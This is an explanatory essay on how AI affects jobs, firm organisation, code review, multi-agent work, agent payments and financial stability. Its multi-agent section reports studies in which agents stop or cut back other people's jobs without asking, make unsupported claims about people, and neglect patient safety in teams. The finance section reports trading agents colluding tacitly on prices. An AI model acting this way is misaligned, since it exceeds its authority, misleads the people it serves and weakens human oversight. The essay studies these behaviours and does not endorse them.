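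Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest rate since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Pay grew this slowly even though few people were looking for work, which can lead employers to compete for staff by raising pay. This is consistent with workers having less bargaining power, but it doesn't establish that AI is the reason. Mass replacement of workers would normally raise unemployment, which has not risen.

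### Fewer hires or lost jobs

If AI is reducing employment anywhere, programmers should be among the first affected. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) examined jobs that involve a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7 percent of American employment. They found that the number of these jobs grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

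Software companies might have stopped growing for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in online services. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. Relative to this benchmark, the number of programmers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it did before. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs, on a base of about 5.7 million.

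Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed half a million jobs. Many of these people would have found other work, some of which may now involve programming. A tax change in 2022 also made software development more expensive. In one statistical test, the trend broke in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance when the researchers defined programmers more broadly or narrowly. But the gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when employers had had time to react, and growth in the jobs least exposed to AI didn't slow as consistently.

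Employment totals can't show whether companies are dismissing people or just hiring fewer. A hypothetical company with 1,000 programmers, of whom 100 leave each year by choice, could arrive at the same number in two ways:

| | Before AI | Fewer hires | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires | 150 | 110 | 150 |
| Leave by choice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dismissed | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Programmers after a year | 1,050 | 1,010 | 1,010 |

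For programmers, the evidence points more towards slower hiring than dismissals. Job advertisements for software developers on the website Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023 before levelling off, while total employment kept growing and average pay showed no break in trend. Crane and Soto also cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to the least exposed.

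Dismissing 40 programmers has different political effects from not hiring 40. The dismissed programmers know what happened to them and can protest together, whereas the people who would have been hired don't know it and have no employer to strike against. Programmers who already have jobs keep most of their bargaining power for now, but fewer people are learning to do the work.

Employers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do. Crane and Soto note that a company might freeze hiring before it has seen any productivity gain, to avoid the cost of dismissing people later. Kulveit and colleagues predict that students would stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. These expectations could be partly self-fulfilling, since a company with no junior programmers will eventually have nobody to promote.

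### From lost wages to lost political influence

Even if wages became a tiny part of national income, people would still have the vote, which does not depend on having a job. Pensioners can't go on strike, yet democratic governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Supporters of the disempowerment argument can reply that workers defend pensions because they expect to retire one day and want the same treatment. That is true, but pensioners' own votes also protect their pensions.

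Norway, the best-known example of a state with both oil wealth and a responsive government, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy avoided this. Established democracies would meet advanced AI with similar advantages, but they could still be vulnerable. In a model of resource-rich regions described by Princeton University, a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can make even a diversified economy with strong institutions dependent on its resource, and the economy may stay dependent after conditions improve.

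As one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected, Norway differs from poor resource-rich countries such as Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain why Norway fared better. Norway also gets about 70 percent of its public revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people as teachers, nurses and soldiers. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large resource income, but it doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly any of its people.

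Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Their resource income per person was similar, at slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Resource income therefore doesn't determine whether a population will be poor. But both countries had autocratic rulers throughout, so Omanis got good public services without gaining control of the government. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in such states partly to rulers' fear of revolt.

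A government's fear of revolt depends on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this protection by automating surveillance and security. Votes also depend on people, because they only count if officials carry out the result. The political argument therefore depends more on who does the state's own work than on what happens to wages. A country where workers earned a tiny share of national income could still be a healthy democracy if people staffed its courts, army and ministries, while a country with high wages could have a government that no longer needed anyone's consent to use force.

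Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance applies here too, since people who noticed their influence shrinking could demand different policies, and might do so even before the technology arrived. He compares this early reaction to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI.

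Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, which would make resistance harder to organise. Slow change also gives people less reason to act at any particular moment, especially if companies mostly replace staff by not hiring. Jedlička is right that a scenario without organised opposition is incomplete, but neither side can yet say how strong that opposition would be. His critique makes permanent disempowerment look less certain, but it doesn't show that people would respond in time.

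How people receive money would also affect how much influence they keep. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. A parliament can cut a yearly benefit in its next budget. Taking away shares that citizens legally own would be harder, although a government that controlled the courts could do that too. Both proposals assume that governments can collect the money.

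### Whether people choose to stop working

Losing a job can harm people even if their income is replaced. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups who don't work or don't need to. It finds that people who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives and have worse mental and physical health, and that lost income explains only part of this. Studies of mass layoffs and factory closures suggest that unemployment causes the harm. People who retire by choice, by contrast, generally report high wellbeing.

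When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can improve even though their income and daily routine have not changed. They now count as retired, and nobody expects them to look for a job any more. This suggests that some of the harm of unemployment comes from stigma rather than from not working. The stigma might fade if AI displaced everyone at once, but people without work would probably still feel it if AI displaced only some occupations.

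The review also found that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, including many who win large sums. People who depend financially on a spouse tend to do well if the arrangement suits them, but can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship. Government jobs have given citizens of the Gulf states a good living. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 percent. Chan and colleagues warn that this can leave people dependent on the state and unwilling to take other jobs at normal wages.

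None of these groups closely resembles a society in which AI does most of the work. People who retire by choice are often healthier and wealthier to begin with, so comparing them with the unemployed probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing. The reviewers, who work at the AI developer Google DeepMind, also chose the studies using their own judgement and did not try to cover every one. Still, choice appears to matter in several very different groups. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash payments such as a universal income would be valuable but "highly insufficient" on their own. They recommend giving people a say in when and how they leave work, and offering alternatives such as volunteering and civic roles. An employer has little reason to offer staff that choice once it can easily replace them, so workers are more likely to get it if they negotiate while employers still need them.

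## How companies are organised when AI coordinates the work

AI can replace some of a company's managers as well as its other staff. Managers decide what the company makes and buys, assign the work and check the results. If AI agents do this, the company may find it harder to give up AI than if it had only automated separate tasks, because it would also need people who know how the tasks fit together.

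### Make or buy

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another on a market. His answer was that using a market has its own costs. Buyers have to find out who sells what at which price, negotiate contracts and check that they get what they paid for. An employer can simply tell staff what to do, but has to hire and supervise them. A company will therefore do a task itself if

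$$\text{production} + \text{organising} < \text{price} + \text{search} + \text{bargaining} + \text{monitoring}$$

Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work inside a company. The telephone would make companies smaller if it lowered market costs more, and larger if it lowered internal costs more.

AI agents could have either effect. Suppose that, before AI, a furniture maker employs draughtspeople to produce its technical drawings and pays outside firms for deliveries. In the middle column of figures, agents halve the costs of using the market and cut organising costs by a fifth. In the last column, they halve organising costs and cut market costs by a fifth.

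| Invented figures, € thousand a year | Before AI | Agents help more with buying | Agents help more with managing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings: outside price | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Drawings: search | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Drawings: bargaining | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Drawings: monitoring | 60 | 30 | 48 |
| Drawings: total cost of buying | 520 | 450 | 492 |
| Drawings: own production | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Drawings: organising | 100 | 80 | 50 |
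| Drawings: total cost of making | 500 | 480 | 450 |
| Deliveries: total cost of buying | 370 | 320 | 350 |
| Deliveries: total cost of doing them itself | 380 | 364 | 340 |
| What the company does itself | Drawings | Neither | Both |

Without its agents, the company that buys everything would pay €120,000 more a year and need purchasing staff, while the company that does everything itself would pay €90,000 more and need supervisors. The first company would be in greater trouble if its suppliers had stopped dealing with human buyers, because it no longer has a drawing office to fall back on.

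### Two predictions about the size of companies

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use. Agents could learn prices, negotiate terms and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also bargain with many sellers at once and continue for months, since it needs only computing power to keep running. This would greatly change what companies make themselves and what they buy. By Coase's reasoning, companies would shrink unless the cost of organising work internally fell by as much.

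Some of these savings could disappear once everybody has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that cheap, tailored job applications may flood employers and make good candidates harder to find, and that sellers may get better at obscuring their prices. Buyers may also have to choose between their own agent and an online marketplace's. The marketplace's agent is likely to work more smoothly there, but it may steer customers towards the marketplace's preferred products and make it harder for them to leave the marketplace. A company that bought everything through such an agent would become dependent on a new supplier.

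Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that AI will make companies larger and give local managers less freedom. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning because much of the knowledge that an economy needs is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey. He argued that no central planner could collect all this in time, so the people on the spot had to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens his argument by turning local know-how into data that a head office can copy and by letting the head office process far more of it.

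Their model gives a condition under which central ownership produces more value than local ownership, once local knowledge can be transferred:

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of branches and *K* is how many of them head office can take into account. α is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that the manager could obtain without head office, and λ is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when head office coordinates the branches. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if head office can only keep track of 20 cafés, coordination must make effort six times as valuable to meet the condition. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough. Central control can sometimes be worthwhile at lower values of λ, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

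Retail chains centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These examples show that companies can use information technology to centralise decisions, but they are weak evidence about AI agents. Retail concentration also has other causes, such as the buying power of large chains.

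In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters also have know-how, for example in marketing and supply chains, and that AI could pass it to the branches. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see the prospect of a one-person company worth a billion dollars as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of decentralisation. Such a company would be large by value but tiny by headcount, so they disagree partly about which of the two to measure.

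It is unclear under either prediction how dependent companies would become on AI. A branch manager who follows a plan from headquarters gets no practice at making one. An independent restaurant owner still makes the decisions, but may never have learned to forecast demand without AI.

### More code, but not much more software

Software companies offer the best early evidence of how AI changes a whole chain of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer, before and after adopting an AI tool, with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all the tools, which ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

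| Measure of activity | Multiple of what it would otherwise have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They could not measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

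Their explanation is that people still do some of the later steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has one AI stage, *A*, and one human stage, *H*, with equal weight. Both start at 1:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

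If AI multiplies a company's code output by 2.8 and the human work stays the same, total output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. But if the company also doubled the capacity of the human stage, total output would reach 2.3 times its old level. A company that has already automated its coding therefore has a strong reason to automate the remaining human steps.

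### The pressure to stop reading the code

One of those steps is code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

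At one company, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Using difference-in-differences, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied developers' output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so most other companies would probably gain less.

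Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Because the total had grown, people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but roughly nine times as many went without any human review.

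Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and gives little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want someone accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has instructed its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

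Dropping human review would raise output but would also deepen technology dependence, because engineers learn how a product works by reading each other's changes. If the AI then became unavailable, they would have to study the code before they could safely repair it. This would not yet be a serious obstacle for the company that He and colleagues studied, whose code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. Even if nobody had read any of the added lines, 300 engineers reading 300 lines an hour each could read them all in about a week. But a company with 30 engineers and 50 million unread lines would need about three and a half years, and understanding the code would take longer than reading it. Some engineers might also leave rather than work without AI, judging by how many avoided working without it in METR's failed experiment.

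### When agents work in teams

A company could have AI agents review each other's work instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

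Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts of the program. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model on its own therefore doesn't show how a team of copies will behave.

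Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the results of the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

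These results come from one company's models and from tasks with a built-in conflict. The single agents also spent more money per patient, so the gap partly reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a company can replace human reviewers just by adding more agents.

Agents can also interfere with each other when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 77 situations in which several people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each person. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

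| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, percent of the best possible | 64 | 30 |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, percent of the best possible | 92 | 81 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked, percent | 84.3 | 70.5 |

In the fourth setting, which covered group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. The reasons for failure varied. Many agents in large groups never did anything. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking. In the group bookings, Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half the runs.

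The remedies varied too. In the clinic, agents offered patients later dates too readily, and clearer instructions raised success to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's result. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped, but groups of 16 still did not match a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no such leader.

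Identical agents can fail even when their goals don't conflict. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a situation in which nine agents each have a job to complete. Service A can handle six jobs and service B two. All the agents have the same evidence that A is working, but they cannot see each other's choices. If they all choose A, only six jobs get done. If two or three choose B instead, eight get done. If each agent chooses A with a probability of 81 percent and B otherwise, about 7.3 get done on average.

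Paliskara and colleagues' comparison resembles Coase's, because a single agent allocates work much as a manager does, while separate agents must reach agreements as buyers and sellers do. The results therefore give some support to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view that AI favours central control. But the simulated agents lacked the prices that show people in a market which jobs are worth most. An experiment that let agents pay each other for computing time would be a fairer test.

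### Who could overrule or rebuild the process

Managers can overrule a bad decision only if they notice it. Suppose agents make 2,000 purchasing decisions a day, 1 percent of them bad, and a manager has time to check 40 at random. On average she finds one bad decision every two and a half days, during which the agents make 50 bad ones. If their error rate doubled, she would find two in the same period, which could easily be chance. She may have full authority to stop the agents but no clear reason to use it. Someone who used to do the purchasing would know which decisions to check first, but the company may no longer employ anyone with that experience.

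Software companies keep better records than most companies. Their systems store every change to the code, so an engineer can undo one that causes trouble, although this becomes harder once later changes build on it. Records of what AI agents did may also omit the reasons. A purchasing log might show that a furniture maker dropped a timber supplier in March, but not that the supplier's boards had warped. Staff rebuilding the purchasing process without the agents would have to rediscover many such details.

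Complete records can be too long for people to use. Srinivasan and colleagues kept transcripts of their agents' work but had another AI model read them to find out which agents had noticed a problem. In one run through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' situations, a team of agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Much of this is probably the same text processed repeatedly, but a company with many such teams would still need AI to read its records. If it lost all access to AI, it would still have the records but no quick way to find the reasons behind a decision.

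It is also unclear who would be liable when an AI-run process causes harm. Ordinary contract and negligence law still applies to companies that use AI, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that liability and insurance rules for AI itself were "yet to be written". They expect laws in fields such as health and finance may continue to require human oversight, which would keep some decisions with people even where central control by AI would be cheaper.

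The public may still blame a person when an AI shares responsibility for a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged serious mistakes where it was unclear how two team members shared responsibility. Participants held a person more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was another human. These were opinions about imagined cases, not court judgments, but they suggest that companies can't rely on people to blame the AI. A company may therefore want a human's name on each decision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Such an approval identifies someone to hold responsible, but it is poor evidence that this person understood the change or could have made it without AI.

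## Money, payments and financial markets that run on AI

A furniture maker that lets AI agents choose its suppliers will probably want them to pay the suppliers too. Banks and investment funds face a similar decision about whether to let AI agents lend and trade. Mistakes in payments and trading spread further than mistakes inside one company, because money can be hard to get back once it is sent, and share sales affect the price for other owners. Central banks and courts have wide powers over money and markets, but those powers only help if officials can use them in time.

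### What money does

People use money to pay for things (means of payment), to state prices and debts (unit of account) and to save for later (store of value).

So far AI has mainly affected money as a means of payment. Agents can pay by card or with stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The unit of account stays the same because prices are still in dollars. Agents could change how people store value if they kept moving savings to whichever bank paid the most interest. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England is concerned about this because faster withdrawals would leave banks and regulators less time to react.

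Outside the United States, agent payments could also change which currency people use. The investment firm Keyrock found that 98.6 percent of agents' stablecoin payments used USDC, a token pegged to the dollar (cited in OpenZeppelin, 2026). A European company whose agents paid this way would rely on a private American issuer for purchases it could have made in euros.

### One purchase, step by step

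Suppose the furniture maker's agent detects that varnish is low and orders $200 worth. The owner authorised this in advance by setting a budget and listing approved sellers. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes several competing schemes for recording such permissions, so that an agent can make thousands of small payments without the owner approving each one.

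The seller then has to tell the company's agent apart from a program using a stolen card. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* offers a "Trusted Agent Protocol" for this purpose. According to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*, the seller needs no new equipment if the agent pays by card, because Visa's system works with cards and checkouts already in use.

The main method for stablecoin payments is a protocol named x402. When an AI agent requests something that costs money, the seller's website replies with a standard "Payment Required" code. The agent then sends the tokens directly to the seller, and neither needs an account with the other (CoinDesk, *Visa, Mastercard and Ripple back x402 as agent payments average 32 cents*, 2026).

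| Step | Card | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Owner gives the agent a card credential with limits | Owner puts tokens in a digital wallet and sets limits |
| Identity | The bank knows who holds the card | The seller may see only a wallet address |
| Payment | The bank approves it within seconds | The agent sends tokens straight to the seller |
| Settlement | The seller usually gets the money within days | Usually final within seconds or minutes |
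| Dispute | The buyer can ask the bank to reverse the charge | The seller has to agree to a refund, or a court has to order one |

Stablecoins are mostly useful for very small purchases, where card fees are high relative to the price. OpenZeppelin puts the minimum card fee at about 30 cents, which hardly matters for $200 of varnish but is about twice the price of a 14-cent piece of data.

If an AI agent orders gloss varnish when its owner wanted matt, it is unclear who should pay for the mistake. The agent had permission, the card was genuine and the seller delivered what the agent ordered. Mastercard describes the credentials in such cases as valid "but still misaligned with intent". *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, lists liability for erroneous payments among the questions that regulators and the industry still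 have to settle. Until they do, the owner will probably bear the loss unless the seller accepts a return.

### Payments that agents really make

Companies that sell payment services publish most of the figures on agent payments. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), Oobit, one of these companies, quotes daily totals from the data firm Artemis. Artemis also supplied the data for Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*. Vaughn (2026), in *Visa/Artemis*, reports the average payment in those data.

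| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Visa and Artemis, cited by Vaughn | Up to April 2026 | 109.6 million | about $15 million | $0.14 |
| Artemis, cited by Oobit | One day in April or May 2026 | 150,000 to 200,000 | $60,000 to $80,000 | about $0.40 |
| CoinDesk | 30 days to mid-July 2026 | 75 million | $24 million | $0.32 |

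CoinDesk's 30-day figure is more than twelve times what Artemis's daily totals would add up to over the same number of days. Use may have grown that much by July, but the sources probably also count different things. CryptoSlate gives an adjusted figure of only 2.89 million x402 payments a month. Raw counts are easy to inflate, because anyone with two wallets can use software to send thousands of payments between them at little cost.

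Even the highest count of x402 transactions is small compared with card payments. Visa handles roughly 300 billion transactions a year. At July's rate, x402 would handle 900 million a year, or 0.3 percent as many, and at CryptoSlate's adjusted rate about 0.01 percent. At July's rate, x402 payments would total about $290 million a year. CryptoSlate also quotes a McKinsey estimate that agents could be involved in up to $1 trillion of American retail sales by 2030, but that estimate includes card purchases, so it isn't directly comparable with the x402 total.

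Several well-known products have delivered less than their announcements suggested. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT, and to send shoppers to merchants' own checkouts. Santander and Mastercard completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, but in a controlled environment. Open USD, a stablecoin backed by banks and card companies, had not launched when Merit Systems' *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) appeared in July.

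Financial firms are using AI agents more, but seldom let them act freely. The most recent British evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Business Quarter reports that 80 percent of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support human decisions. Forty-six percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

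Breeden said in June that shoppers and merchants mostly used agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves. Very few people therefore depend on agent payments yet. If all agent payment services closed, nearly all buyers could still pay without them. Firms that sell data and computing power for a few cents at a time would lose more, because they have no cheap way to charge such small amounts by card.

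### Computing power as money

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 interview that computing power would become the currency of the future. In another interview that year, he wondered whether people might receive a "universal basic compute", a share of an AI model's computing power that they could use, sell or give away. These are separate ideas, because computing power could be worth distributing even if it didn't work well as money.

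Companies that need computing time could pay each other with vouchers for it. A baker would accept the vouchers only if they were easy to sell for ordinary money, and would look up their price in that money before agreeing to a sale.

Hours of computing would be a poor unit of account. Suppose a tenant agrees to a monthly rent of 500 hours of computing when an hour costs €2, making the rent worth €1,000. If newer chips lower the price by 30 percent a year, the rent will be worth only €343 after three years. If a shortage doubles the price instead, the tenant will owe €2,000. Chips lose value as better ones appear, but Cook (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in the speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that AI investment had recently pushed chip prices up significantly. A central bank can change interest rates to steady the value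 of its currency, but nobody can build chip factories quickly enough to steady the price of computing.

Computing is even worse as a store of value. An hour of computing can't be saved, because leaving a chip idle today doesn't add an hour tomorrow. Savers could hold vouchers for future hours, but at the same rate of decline, €10,000 of vouchers would be worth about €1,700 after five years. The vouchers would be worthless if the data centre that issued them went bankrupt.

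A dividend avoids most of these problems because people can sell their share at once. But at present it would be tiny. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* put the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. An advanced AI chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup>, so this equals ten million such chips. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, divided among eight billion people, each person would get

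$$\frac{10^{7} \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx \$22 \text{ a year}$$

A computing dividend worth $1,000 a month for everyone would require about 550 times as much computing power as the world has now, and more if the price fell as supply grew. Most recipients would sell their share to buy food and pay rent, so it would be simpler to give them money. Direct shares of computing power would make more sense if access to AI became scarce, for example if companies outbid households for it. Either way, people who lived on the dividend would lose income whenever voters restricted data centres, which would make such restrictions harder to pass.

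### When lenders and traders use the same model

AI could also make finance more fragile if many firms reached the same decision at the same moment. Suppose, for example, that five banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid a loan. If the banks make their mistakes independently, all five refuse only one such applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and data, they refuse the same people, and one such applicant in ten can't borrow from any of the five. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the banks one at a time would not find the problem.

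Shared models have a similar effect on trading. Suppose ten funds own the same share. On any day, each fund has a 5 percent chance of selling its holding, and each sale lowers the price by 1 percent. If the funds decide independently, the probability that at least five of them sell on the same day is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,10-j} \approx 0.00006$$

| Invented figures | Ten separate models | One shared model |
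|---|---|---|
| Average daily effect of sales on the price | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Days on which at least five funds sell | 1 in about 15,700 | 1 in 20 |
| Usual fall on such a day | 5% | 10% |

Such a day would happen about once in 62 years if the funds used separate models, and about once a month if they shared one. Real funds fall somewhere between these extremes, because even people who use different models read the same news. The example also leaves out the further selling that a 10 percent fall can force on other investors who have borrowed against their shares.

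Not all the evidence suggests AI makes this worse. Cook described a laboratory-style experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in which AI agents relied more on data than human investors did and were less likely to follow the crowd. This could mean fewer price bubbles. But the experiment looked at whether investors copy each other, and funds that use the same model can all sell at once without copying anyone. In He's study of ChatGPT outages, retail investors' opinions were more alike while the chatbot was working, which suggests that shared advice can lead people to trade alike even when they place the orders themselves.

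Agents might also learn to keep prices away from their competitive level. The Chinese news article *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that kept responding to each other's actions ended up manipulating prices without communicating. Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, also warned of tacit collusion in his speech *AI and Central Banking* (2025). Such collusion would be hard to prosecute under laws that require an agreement between people.

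These risks are mostly in the future. Fewer than one in ten firms in the British survey expected to let agents execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades on its own. Breeden said trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, to learn what makes agents herd before trading agents become common.

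### Many banks, few suppliers

Banks that make different decisions can still fail together if they rely on the same supplier. In the British survey, third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. In the previous survey, the top three accounted for 73 percent of reported cloud providers but 44 percent of model providers (Lewis Silkin, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI*, 2024). Finance therefore resembles the wider AI industry, where there is more competition among models than among the cloud companies that run them.

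These percentages are based on the number of supplier relationships, not on how much work would stop if a supplier failed. A bank may use one cloud company for its staff newsletter and another for its payments, and the two count equally. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, suggested that authorities also track how critical each supplier's service is and how easily a firm could replace it.

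In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, causing losses of about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. This is the clearest example of a common point of failure, although it did not involve AI. A bad update to a widely used AI model could be harder to notice than crashed computers, because a credit model, for example, might keep answering quickly but give worse answers.

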